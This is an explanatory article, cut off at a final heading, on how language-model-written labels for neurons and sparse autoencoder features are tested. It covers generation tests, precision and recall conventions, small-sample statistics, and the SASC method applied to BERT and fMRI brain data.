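# Testing neuron explanations with newly generated text

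## How neuron labels are made and tested

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in plain words what the parts inside another language model respond to. Each description is a label of a few words, such as "legal terms and court case references", and researchers have labeled millions of parts across several models. A label is a guess from a limited set of examples, so it needs checking. In one check, called the generation test, a language model writes new text that fits the label, and researchers run that text through the original model to see whether the part responds.

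### Neurons, features and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for every token, called its activation. A neuron might output 0 on most tokens and 7 on "Tuesday", which would suggest that it is related to days of the week. Researchers usually define a neuron's activation on a whole text as its highest activation on any token in that text.

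People used to find the patterns a neuron responds to by reading texts and activations side by side, which doesn't scale. Even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all of them. They did this because, according to OpenAI's post of the same title, looking inside a model might reveal biased shortcuts or deception that its outputs may not.

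Many neurons resist a short label. They are often "polysemantic", which means that they activate in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each concept lies along a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those combinations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that takes the model's internal activity at one layer, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a list c in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original from c:

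c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to minimize the sum of two penalties. The first, the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, preserves the information in x. The second, a constant times the sum of the entries of c, pushes most of those entries to zero. Each row of M is a direction in the model's internal activity, called a feature, and the matching entry of c is that feature's activation on the token.

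In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 131,000 features each on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, only 30 to 66 of those features are active at once, depending on the layer. Features and neurons can be labelled and tested in much the same way, since both give one number per token.

### The usual labelling pipeline

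Most labelling work still follows the method of Bills and colleagues, which uses three models. *Automated Interpretability*, seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), calls them the subject, the explainer and the simulator. The subject is the model under study, which for Bills and colleagues was GPT-2 XL. They ran it on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The explainer, GPT-4, then read some of these texts with their activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Strongly activating examples worked better for this than random ones.

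Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to SAE features, using 64-token fragments from a web corpus. They rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-4 only five of the top 20 fragments.

The label depends on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and compared ways of choosing them. On average, samples from the whole activation range worked better than the strongest examples alone. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample produced a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Accuracy at distinguishing activating texts from others was 93% with the wider label and 74% with the narrower one. But for another feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label about food, with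 89% accuracy, while the wider sample produced a confused label about prepositions and possession, with 54% accuracy, barely above chance.

Once a label exists, the simulator puts it to use. It receives the label and a text without the activations, and predicts for each token how strongly the neuron will activate. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a, that is, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

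r = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion. A score of 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative score means predictions tend to be high where activations are low. Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five features in an early layer of a small model, including 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for the legal label quoted above, and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". The last label is so vague that it's hard to say how the simulator could have used it.

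Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones inside the model and measures how much the model's output changes. This takes a lot of compute, and they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

The score depends heavily on which texts enter the correlation. The usual choice is "top-and-random" text. Cunningham and colleagues used five fragments on which the feature activates strongly and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. They say that random text alone would be preferable with a large enough sample. But a random sample of 640 tokens will probably contain no strong activations to predict unless the feature is very common. Including the top texts guarantees some, but it also makes the task easier, because a label that picks out the strongest cases can score well without being right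 about anything in between. When the team rescored its labels on random fragments only, the scores fell sharply. SAE features still beat alternatives such as random directions, most clearly in the early layers.

Even with the help of the top texts, the vast majority of OpenAI's labels scored poorly. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8, less than 1% of the total. It also warned that high-scoring labels might fail on text unlike the text used for scoring, since they only describe a correlation. The measure is still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much such scores vary, prompts a model for predictions between 0 and 10 and correlates them with the real activations.

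Detection scoring requires less of the judging model. Paulo and colleagues give it a label and five existing texts, in random order, and ask which texts have the property the label describes. In one example from their prompt, the label concerns American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The model answers 1 or 0 for each text, and the researchers compare its answers with the texts that actually activated the feature. The model does not have to identify which token was responsible. The researchers put the cost for 100,000 features at $588 with Llama 70B, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

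The two scores agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.44 over 800 labels. They matched human ratings of 81 labels about equally well (0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation), so on that evidence detection, the cheaper method, is nearly as good. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, uses a detection score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines this score as the share of held-out texts on which the judge's yes or no matches whether the feature was active.

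### The generation test, step by step

Simulation and detection both rely on natural text, which means text from an existing corpus. The generation test makes its own:

1. Start from the label alone. The model that writes the texts sees none of the examples behind the label.
2. Prompt that model for several new texts that fit the label.
3. Get control texts, which do not fit the label. The same model can write them, or they can come from a corpus. Some versions of the test leave them out.
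4. Run every text through the model that contains the neuron. This is an ordinary forward pass, the computation a model does whenever it reads, and it yields an activation for each token.
5. Keep the highest activation in each text.
6. Turn these numbers into a score, either by counting the texts that pass a firing threshold or by comparing the fitting texts with the control texts.

The step 2 prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) specifies natural, grammatical sentences of 15 to 30 words that match the label unambiguously, with varied subjects and scenarios. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that fit each label and five neutral ones. They take the feature's highest activation in each sentence because a feature may reasonably activate on only one token.

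Studies differ most in the last step. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activation above zero as firing. *SAGE* (2025) uses a much stricter threshold, half the highest activation found in the ten strongest natural texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set no threshold. A label passes if the mean activation over its fitting texts exceeds the mean over the control texts, even slightly.

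An invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose that a neuron carries the label "kitchen utensils" and that its highest activation on natural text is 12. A language model writes three sentences to fit the label and three controls, and the forward pass gives these made-up activations:

| Text | Fits the label | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| She stirred the soup with a wooden spoon. | yes | 9.1, on "spoon" |
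| The whisk still smelled of eggs. | yes | 7.4, on "whisk" |
| He sharpened the knife before lunch. | yes | 0.8, on "knife" |
| The train to Leeds left ten minutes late. | no | 0.0 |
| My sister plays the cello on Sundays. | no | 0.3, on "cello" |
| They painted the shed green last spring. | no | 0.0 |

Suppose the neuron's activations in the spoon sentence are 0.6 on "stirred", 1.1 on "soup", 2.0 on "wooden", 9.1 on "spoon" and zero elsewhere. The average over the nine tokens, including the full stop, is only 1.4, so a strong response to one word would look like a weak response to the sentence. Keeping the highest value avoids this problem.

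With a firing threshold of 6, half the maximum, two of the three fitting texts count as active, so the hit rate is 67%. With a threshold of zero, the hit rate is 100%, but one of the three control texts also counts as active. Hit rates from studies with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable. The label also easily passes a comparison of means, since the mean activation is 5.8 for the fitting texts and 0.1 for the controls. The zero threshold and the comparison of means are both lenient, and their scores don't show the most informative result, that the neuron hardly responds to a knife.

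The simulation score would probably have missed the knife as well, for a different reason. It is computed on five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, and the label is used only afterwards, to predict the neuron's activations on them. If the neuron really responds only to spoons and whisks, all five top texts will mention spoons or whisks, and "kitchen utensils" will predict those activations well. The label's mistake can show up only if one of the five random texts mentions a knife or some other utensil that doesn't activate the neuron. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that the random sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues make this argument with a neuron for the year 2000 and a label that also includes 2001.

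The generation test works in the other direction, using the label to produce the texts. Anything the label describes is therefore likely to appear in them, even if it is rare in a corpus. The test mostly misses what the neuron responds to outside the label, so it checks precision much more than recall.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used generated text to choose between candidate labels in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, and Huang and colleagues used it later that year to audit GPT-4's labels. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described the method, which it called "generation" scoring, as one of several ways to score SAE labels. In its version, a model writes ten texts for each label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. The group tested 300 labels for features of a GPT-2 autoencoder and found that, for a significant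 fraction of them, the generated sentences did not activate the feature. It suggested that the model that wrote the sentences may have been too weak, or that the labels may have left out some context the feature needs.

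## What the test measures: precision and recall

A label can wrongly include texts on which the neuron doesn't fire, and it can leave out texts on which the neuron does. A neuron fires on a text when its activation passes the firing threshold. We can count the two kinds of error separately by sorting texts according to whether they fit the label and whether the neuron fires on them.

### Hit rate and coverage

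Here is the result for an invented neuron and label, over a million sentences:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 2,700 | 7,300 | 10,000 |
| Doesn't fit | 300 | 989,700 | 990,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The hit rate is the probability that the neuron fires on a text that fits the label. Coverage is the probability that a text fits the label, given that the neuron fires on it.

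hit rate = P(fires | fits) = 2,700 / 10,000 = 27%

coverage = P(fits | fires) = 2,700 / 3,000 = 90%

This label is much too broad, since the neuron does not fire on almost three quarters of the sentences that fit it. But the label describes nine in ten of the sentences that make the neuron fire, so it would look good to anyone who read only those.

Both fractions have the same numerator, the texts that fit and fire. It follows that

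hit rate × P(fits) = P(fits and fires) = coverage × P(fires)

or, in the example, 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.90 × 0.003 = 0.0027. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the hit rate can't exceed P(fires) / P(fits), which is 30% here. This limit is tight for SAE features because they fire so rarely. Paulo and colleagues put activating texts at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and its label fits one in 1,000, the hit rate is at most 10%, even if the label covers every activating text. The equation only holds when all four quantities come from the same collection of texts, so a hit rate from generated text can't simply be combined with frequencies from a corpus.

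A detection score, like a simulation score, would barely reflect the problem with the invented label. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. If the non-activating texts are a random sample, only about 0.7% of them will fit the label (7,300 of 997,000). A judge that applied the label perfectly would classify about 90 of the activating texts and 99 of the others correctly, for an accuracy of about 95%. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that this problem gets worse as features become more specific.

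Real labels are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the available texts, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and a check on similar texts will give that label a perfect score. The paper also reports an informal check in which language models turned some of its labels into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. About half of these labels matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

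*SAEExplainer* has two more extreme cases, both labels from the public website Neuronpedia. One feature was labelled "web development instructions", but texts generated from that label did not activate it. It apparently responds to the programming language Dart, and texts generated from a label that named Dart activated it strongly. The other feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so this label may well have had coverage near 100% and a hit rate near zero. These examples showcase a competing labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such labels are.

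### Why one quantity has several names

Precision and recall usually describe a classifier. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real positives it finds. To apply these terms to a label and a neuron, researchers have to choose which to treat as the prediction and which as the truth, and they have not all made the same choice.

Huang and colleagues treat the label as the prediction. For a label E, a neuron a and a set of texts Q, they define T as the texts that fit E and activate a. Then

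precision = |T| / |{q in Q : q fits E}|

recall = |T| / |{q in Q : a(q) > 0}|

so precision is the hit rate and recall is coverage. They call a fitting text that doesn't activate the neuron a Type I error, and an activating text that doesn't fit a Type II error. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", a neuron that stays at zero on "2001" is a Type I error, and one that activates on "pizza" is a Type II error. The invented label above makes 7,300 Type I errors and 300 Type II errors.

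It is equally natural to treat the neuron as a detector and ask how reliably it detects its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) do this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They ask whether a feature for harmful requests fires on all harmful requests or only on some, and they call the answer "sensitivity", another word for recall. (Their test generates texts from activating examples and doesn't use the label.) If the neuron is the detector, the hit rate is recall and coverage is precision.

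*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that switching between the two views only swaps false positives and false negatives. The three researchers call the choice arbitrary and side with Huang and colleagues. Six months later, they used the opposite convention in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which defines recall as the hit rate and precision as coverage.

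"Sensitivity" also has two meanings. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier of texts, so they use a label's sensitivity to mean its coverage, while Tian and colleagues use a feature's sensitivity to mean its hit rate. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating labels, uses neither word. Its "clarity" measures how well activations separate generated texts from natural ones, and its "purity" is close to coverage averaged over many firing thresholds.

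| Study | Name for hit rate | Name for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | precision | recall |
| EleutherAI | precision | recall |
| Paulo and colleagues | precision | recall, sensitivity |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Yan and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Tian and colleagues | sensitivity | not measured |
| Puri and colleagues | clarity (related measure) | purity (related measure) |

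A reader who mixes up the conventions will draw the wrong conclusion. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* describes automatic labels as "high recall but low precision", meaning they are too broad. Under the definitions of Yan and colleagues, the same phrase would mean the labels are too narrow.

### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show what each quantity misses. A neuron in a vision model fires on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron fires on three of the six. Four candidate labels then score as follows, where intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that fit and fire divided by the number that do either:

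| Label | Hit rate | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| cat | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The hit rate rules out "animal" but can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". A generation test with the label "cat" would produce only text about cats, the neuron would fire on all of it, and the test wouldn't show that the neuron also fires on dogs. Coverage has the opposite weakness, since it can't rule out labels that are too broad, such as "animal".

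This is a serious limitation for polysemantic neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a neuron as responding to one concept or another, so a label that names only one of them counts as too specific. Suppose the invented neuron above has several unrelated meanings, and a new label describes one of them exactly. The label fits 600 sentences, and the neuron fires on all of them. The hit rate is 100%, but coverage is 20%, because the other 2,400 sentences that activate the neuron have nothing to do with the label. Puri and colleagues found a feature like this, where the label captured the main meaning but purity was low.

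The test may miss even some cases that the label covers. EleutherAI raised this objection using the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A generation test should show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature. But the model that writes the texts might produce sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop", so part of what the feature responds to would go untested.

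The same habit can also let the broad label pass. A measured hit rate is an average over the forms that the generator happens to write:

hit rate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here w is the share of generated texts in which a form appears, and h is the hit rate for that form. If eight of ten generated sentences contain "don't stop" and the other two are about bus stops, the hit rate is 80%. But if only 5% of the sentences with "stop" in a corpus have "don't" or "won't" before it, the hit rate on natural text is 5%.

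Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and placing each in a sentence. That should give good variety for a label such as "days of the week". It helps less with a feature like the one for "stop", where the relevant variation is in the surrounding words.

### Checking the scores themselves

The hit rate and coverage each miss one kind of error. Oikarinen and colleagues used two sanity checks to test 18 candidates for a single score that catches both. In the missing-labels check, they took the correct record of which inputs contain a concept and erased half of the positive entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they marked random additional inputs as positive until the number of positives doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They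 required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

They ran the checks on vision and language models in eight settings, and also on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The percentages below are the shares of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Score | Half the labels erased | Labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (their precision) | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
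| Coverage (their recall) | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Difference of mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

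F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is the same under either naming convention. Cosine similarity is a correlation computed without subtracting each average. The last score in the table summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off. No other score among the 18 passed.

The invented label shows why the hit rate fails to detect missing entries. Erasing half of the label's 10,000 positive entries at random leaves about 5,000. The neuron fires on about 1,350 of these, so the hit rate is still 27%, but coverage drops from 90% to 45%. Doubling the entries instead adds 10,000 random sentences, and the neuron fires on about three of them. Coverage barely changes, but the hit rate falls to 13.5%. Accuracy is poor at detecting either change because almost every sentence neither fits the label nor makes the neuron fire. The original label is correct for 99.2% of the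 million sentences, while a label that fitted none of them would be correct for 99.7%.

The usual simulation score is a correlation computed on a mix of top-activating and random text, and this mix can inflate it. Suppose we record only whether each sentence in the invented example fits the label and whether the neuron fires on it. The correlation between the two is 0.49 over all million sentences, but 0.90 in a sample of half activating and half random sentences, for the same neuron and label. Oversampling the activating texts makes the score behave more like coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1 scores for labels with high simulation scores.

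Oikarinen and colleagues also argue that tests on generated inputs have missing labels. These tests usually count an input as positive if it came from the label's prompt and as negative otherwise, but if the negatives come from a corpus, some of them will fit the label too. Researchers therefore tend to choose scores that missing labels don't affect, such as the difference of mean activations. These scores can't penalise a label for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that generation tests favour specific labels and that nobody should rely on them alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write their control texts specially, which should keep out texts that fit the label, but this still doesn't measure coverage.

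They first suggest measuring the hit rate on generated text and coverage on existing text, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. People, rather than a model, could judge coverage. Alternatively, a separate model could decide whether each input fits the explanation, whatever prompt it came from.

The hit rate still has some use even though it fails a sanity check. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose correct label they knew and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs scored highest at 0.88, followed by F1 at 0.81 and the hit rate alone at 0.80. Coverage scored 0.67 and correlation on top-and-random inputs 0.66, so this experiment favours the hit rate over coverage. However, it used existing inputs and mostly neurons in a model's final layer,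 and the researchers warn that neurons elsewhere may behave differently.

### How much a few texts can tell

Generation tests use very few texts, from five per label in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version to 20 in Huang and colleagues'. If the true hit rate is p and the n texts are independent, the standard error of the measured hit rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives this error for a true hit rate of 60%, along with exact 95% confidence intervals for two possible results:

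| Texts | Standard error | Interval if 60% of texts fire | Interval if all texts fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 15% to 95% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 15 points | 26% to 88% | 69% to 100% |
| 20 | 11 points | 36% to 81% | 83% to 100% |

In a five-text test, all five texts could activate a neuron that does not respond to half of what its label describes. Texts written from the invented label, which has a true hit rate of 27%, would activate the neuron more than half the time in about 13% of five-text tests. This falls to 3% with ten texts and under 1% with 20.

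Averages over many labels are much more reliable than the score for a single label. In a test like EleutherAI's, with 300 labels, sampling ten texts per label adds a standard error of at most about one percentage point to the mean hit rate. Small tests can therefore compare labelling methods reasonably well, though they provide little information about any particular label.

For a firm verdict on one label, Yan and colleagues give a bound that holds whatever the true rate is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a hit rate is no more than

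√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of fitting inputs. An error of at most ten points with 95% confidence requires about 185 of them. If a label fits one text in 1,000, a researcher would have to search roughly 185,000 natural texts to find that many, whereas a language model can write them directly. This is a real advantage of generated text, and it makes samples of five or ten look needlessly small.

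All of these figures assume independent texts, and texts from one prompt are not independent. When a model writes ten sentences in one reply, the earlier sentences are part of its input as it writes the later ones, and they often share a topic or a turn of phrase. If the neuron fires on one, it is then more likely to fire on the next. When the average correlation between these outcomes is ρ, n texts carry about as much information as

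n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent texts. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, ten texts are worth 3.6 independent ones and 20 are worth only 4.2.

Nobody can determine ρ from the texts alone, but Tian and colleagues measured how much their wording overlaps. For the same feature, 27.9% of pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the activating token, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real activating texts. They consider this difference modest. It nearly disappears for runs of at least five tokens, which 4.3% of generated pairs and 3.7% of real pairs shared.

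Sending the same prompt ten times doesn't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found that ten texts from a single query were more varied than texts from separate queries. Separate replies are independent draws from what the model tends to write, so if it tends to write "don't stop", a hundred replies may still contain no "won't stop". More replies would shrink the standard error, but the measured hit rate would converge on the wrong value.

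## SASC: choosing between labels by the response to generated text

A language model can propose several labels for the same neuron, and researchers then have to choose one. In May 2023, Singh and colleagues used generated text to make that choice. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on any "text module", their term for anything that takes in a text and returns a single number. A module can be a neuron or a statistical model that predicts how part of a person's brain responds to language. SASC needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

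### Summarize, then score

SASC first runs the distinct three-word phrases in a corpus through the module. It takes the 50 phrases with the highest responses and picks 30 of them at random, so that the label doesn't depend too heavily on the top few. GPT-3 then generates five candidate labels for the common theme of the 30 phrases. For one brain-response model, phrases such as "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples" led to the label "food preparation".

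In the second step, GPT-3 writes ten texts that fit each candidate and ten control texts that don't. The candidate's score is

score = (mean response to fitting texts − mean response to control texts) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses over the corpus. A score of 1 means that the fitting texts raise the average response by one standard deviation compared with the control texts. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

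Here is an invented example, for a module with a σ of 0.5:

| Candidate | Mean, fitting texts | Mean, control texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| kitchens | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

SASC would choose "cooking". Dividing by σ doesn't affect this choice, since σ is the same for every label of the same module. The control texts can affect it, because GPT-3 writes a new set for each candidate, and a label could score highest if its controls happened to get unusually low responses. Singh and colleagues mention that badly written controls could bias the score and suggest using a large sample of neutral natural text instead.

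### Results on constructed modules and BERT

To find out whether the winning labels were right, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules with known answers. Each module has a hidden key phrase, such as "sports news", and its response is higher the closer a text is in meaning to that phrase, according to an existing model of text similarity. They then compared SASC with a version that skips the scoring step. The table shows how often each recovered the key phrase or an equivalent:

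| Condition | Without scoring | With scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from a relevant dataset | 75% | 88% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 54% | 67% |
| Noisy responses in the first step | 46% | 68% |

Scoring helped in all three conditions. The gain is largest in the last row, but there the researchers added noise only to the first step, so the scoring step could use clean responses to correct the damage. Labels with higher scores were also more often correct. Some failures were near misses, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". Others were too vague to be useful, such as "language" for "ungrammatical".

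These modules are probably easier to label than real neurons because they respond to closeness in meaning, so almost any text on the right topic will raise their response. Activating a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" requires much more specific text.

The second trial used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The modules were "transformer factors", which are directions in BERT's internal activity, much like SAE features. An earlier study had published human labels for some of these factors, and Singh and colleagues scored 31 of those labels against SASC's. SASC's label scored higher in 61% of cases, and its labels averaged 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of label are often of similar quality.

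This comparison is biased towards SASC, which selects its labels for a high score, while the people who wrote the human labels weren't aiming for one. Even so, SASC's advantage is weak. Its 61% win rate is 19 wins out of 31, and a coin toss would do at least that well about one time in seven. The gap in mean scores comes entirely from two factors, for which SASC's labels scored 11.19 and 9.83. Without them, the human labels have a slightly higher mean, at 1.1 to 1.0.

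The label that scored 9.83, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", is suspicious. According to the human label, the same factor responds to lists of nouns. SASC's label contains such a list, so GPT-3 may well have written lists to match it, and the label may have won because of its form, even if culture has nothing to do with the factor.

Wording had a large effect elsewhere too. For one factor, the human label "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90. The two mean nearly the same thing, but the human label singles out the word "left", so GPT-3 probably used that word more often.

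In a further check that did not involve generated text, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the factors and read the labels of the 25 factors that each classifier weighted most heavily. The share of these labels that were relevant to the task was 96% for sorting news by topic, 44% for judging film reviews and 35% for identifying emotions in tweets.

### Why the best label may still be a bad one

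SASC can rank candidate labels by comparing their scores, but it can't certify a label because it doesn't set a score above which we would accept one even with no competitor.

Some of the winning labels in the BERT results should not be accepted. For one factor, SASC's "numbers" beat the human label "Numerical values" by −0.08 to −0.21. The factor responded slightly less to text about numbers than to unrelated text, so both labels failed. Seven of SASC's 31 labels in this comparison scored below zero. When the researchers later summarised the topics of their BERT labels, they left out any that scored below 1 because they considered these less likely to be correct. That cut-off is sensible but arbitrary, and 20 of the 31 labels would miss it.

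A fixed cut-off is also easier to pass for some modules than for others, because σ depends on how often a module responds. A very poor label for a rare feature can easily outscore a perfect label for a common one. For example, a feature that outputs 10 on one phrase in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a σ of about 0.1. If only one in ten fitting texts activates it and no control text does, the difference in means is 1 and the score is 10. A feature that outputs 10 on half of all phrases and zero on the rest has a σ of 5, so a label with a hit rate of 100% and no activation on the control texts would score only 2. A higher score still means a bigger difference in response among labels for the same feature, but scores are not comparable between features.

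Each score is also partly luck, because it rests on only 20 texts. The chosen label has the highest of five such scores, so its score will tend to be too high. A researcher who wants to know how good that label is should therefore score it again on new text. This bias matters much less for simply choosing a label.

### From a model of the brain to the brain

Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to models of brain activity. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scan divides the brain into voxels, cubes 2.6 mm on each side. For each voxel, the researchers fitted an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response from a language model's internal activity as it processes the same words. They labelled 1,500 of these encoding models, and the labels had a mean score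 of 1.27.

That score describes the encoding model, which may be wrong about the brain. When the researchers used the labels alone to predict real responses to new stories, the mean rank correlation was 0.033, which is tiny but reliably above zero. They expected a low correlation because a short label may match very few words in the three test stories. More generally, Antonello (2026) points out in *Language Models* that encoding models are correlational and that claims about causes need experiments.

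Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, ran such an experiment with the same three people. They used SASC to label 500 voxels per person, this time with GPT-4. They then chose 17 voxels per person, with varied labels, from those whose encoding models seemed most trustworthy. GPT-4 wrote 17-paragraph stories in which each paragraph focused on one label, and the participants read them in the scanner. For each voxel, the researchers compared the average response during the paragraph about its label with the average during the other 16, which served as control text.

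Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph. The average increase over all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each participant. fMRI is noisy, so even a perfect label would produce a limited effect. The researchers estimated that limit for the participant who read the most stories. The actual increase was between about a third and a half of the limit, depending on their assumptions.

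In that participant, responses increased the most in the voxels labelled "measurements" (0.79) and "food preparation" (0.60). Three voxels, labelled "emotion", "surprise" and "hair & clothing", responded less to their own paragraph than to the others.

Antonello and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures. A language model rated the paragraphs as matching their labels, and how well a paragraph matched had almost no relation to whether it drove the voxel. The encoding models also predicted the intended responses to the paragraphs. The researchers concluded that the encoding models must often be wrong about the voxels. Consistent with this, voxels responded better when two encoding models, built from different language models, made similar predictions about which phrases would drive them. A generation test on a neuron avoids this source of error because it runs the text through the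 network that contains the neuron.

The experiment slightly favors the labels, because the story prompts also included some of the phrases that drove each encoding model. In other voxels that had the same labels but were not the source of those phrases, the increase was smaller (0.14 compared with 0.19) but still significant.

A voxel that responds as predicted may still have the wrong label. One voxel labelled "birthdays" responded to its paragraph, but the researchers doubt that any part of the cortex specialises in birthdays and think social gatherings are more plausible. Many voxels also seem to respond to more than one thing. When the team tried two different labels for the same voxel, usually only one worked.

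### Which brain regions responded

The same method works on whole regions by averaging over their voxels. Antonello and colleagues tested eight known regions in one participant, and all eight responded significantly more to their own paragraphs. Some labels fit what neuroscientists already believed, such as "body parts" for a region known to respond to bodies. But the occipital face area also passed with the label "personal growth and reflection", which has no obvious connection to faces.

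Three of the eight regions are known to respond to places, and text written for any one of them also activated the other two. To separate them, the researchers searched for labels that would drive one region while suppressing the others, and told GPT-4 to leave out related content. For example, they excluded specific place names from the text about directions. Natural text often mixes the two, so this is a clear advantage of writing new text. The results in the first participant were:

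| Region | New label | Selective response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | location names | yes |
| Parahippocampal place area | unappetizing foods | yes |
| Occipital place area | spatial positioning and directions | no, all three regions responded |

The researchers found selective labels for all three in a second participant. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* states that the method "teased the three apart", but this is fully true only of the second participant.

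The team also searched the prefrontal cortex for small specialised regions that nobody had mapped. They kept the candidates with the most stable labels and wrote stories about four common themes: recognising someone, dialogue, times and measurements. In one participant, 47 of 73 candidate regions responded significantly, but in the other only 21 of 128 did. Some responsive regions were in similar places in both brains, which makes them more credible, but two people are too few to establish a general map.

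Finally, the researchers looked for differences between five regions of the "language network", which some neuroscientists consider functionally indistinguishable. They could not write text that activated one region while suppressing the rest, and they take this as strong support for that view. The strength of that support depends on how reliably the method detects real differences. In the occipital place area, the same approach succeeded in one participant and failed in the other, so it may have missed a difference between the language regions.

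## The 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons

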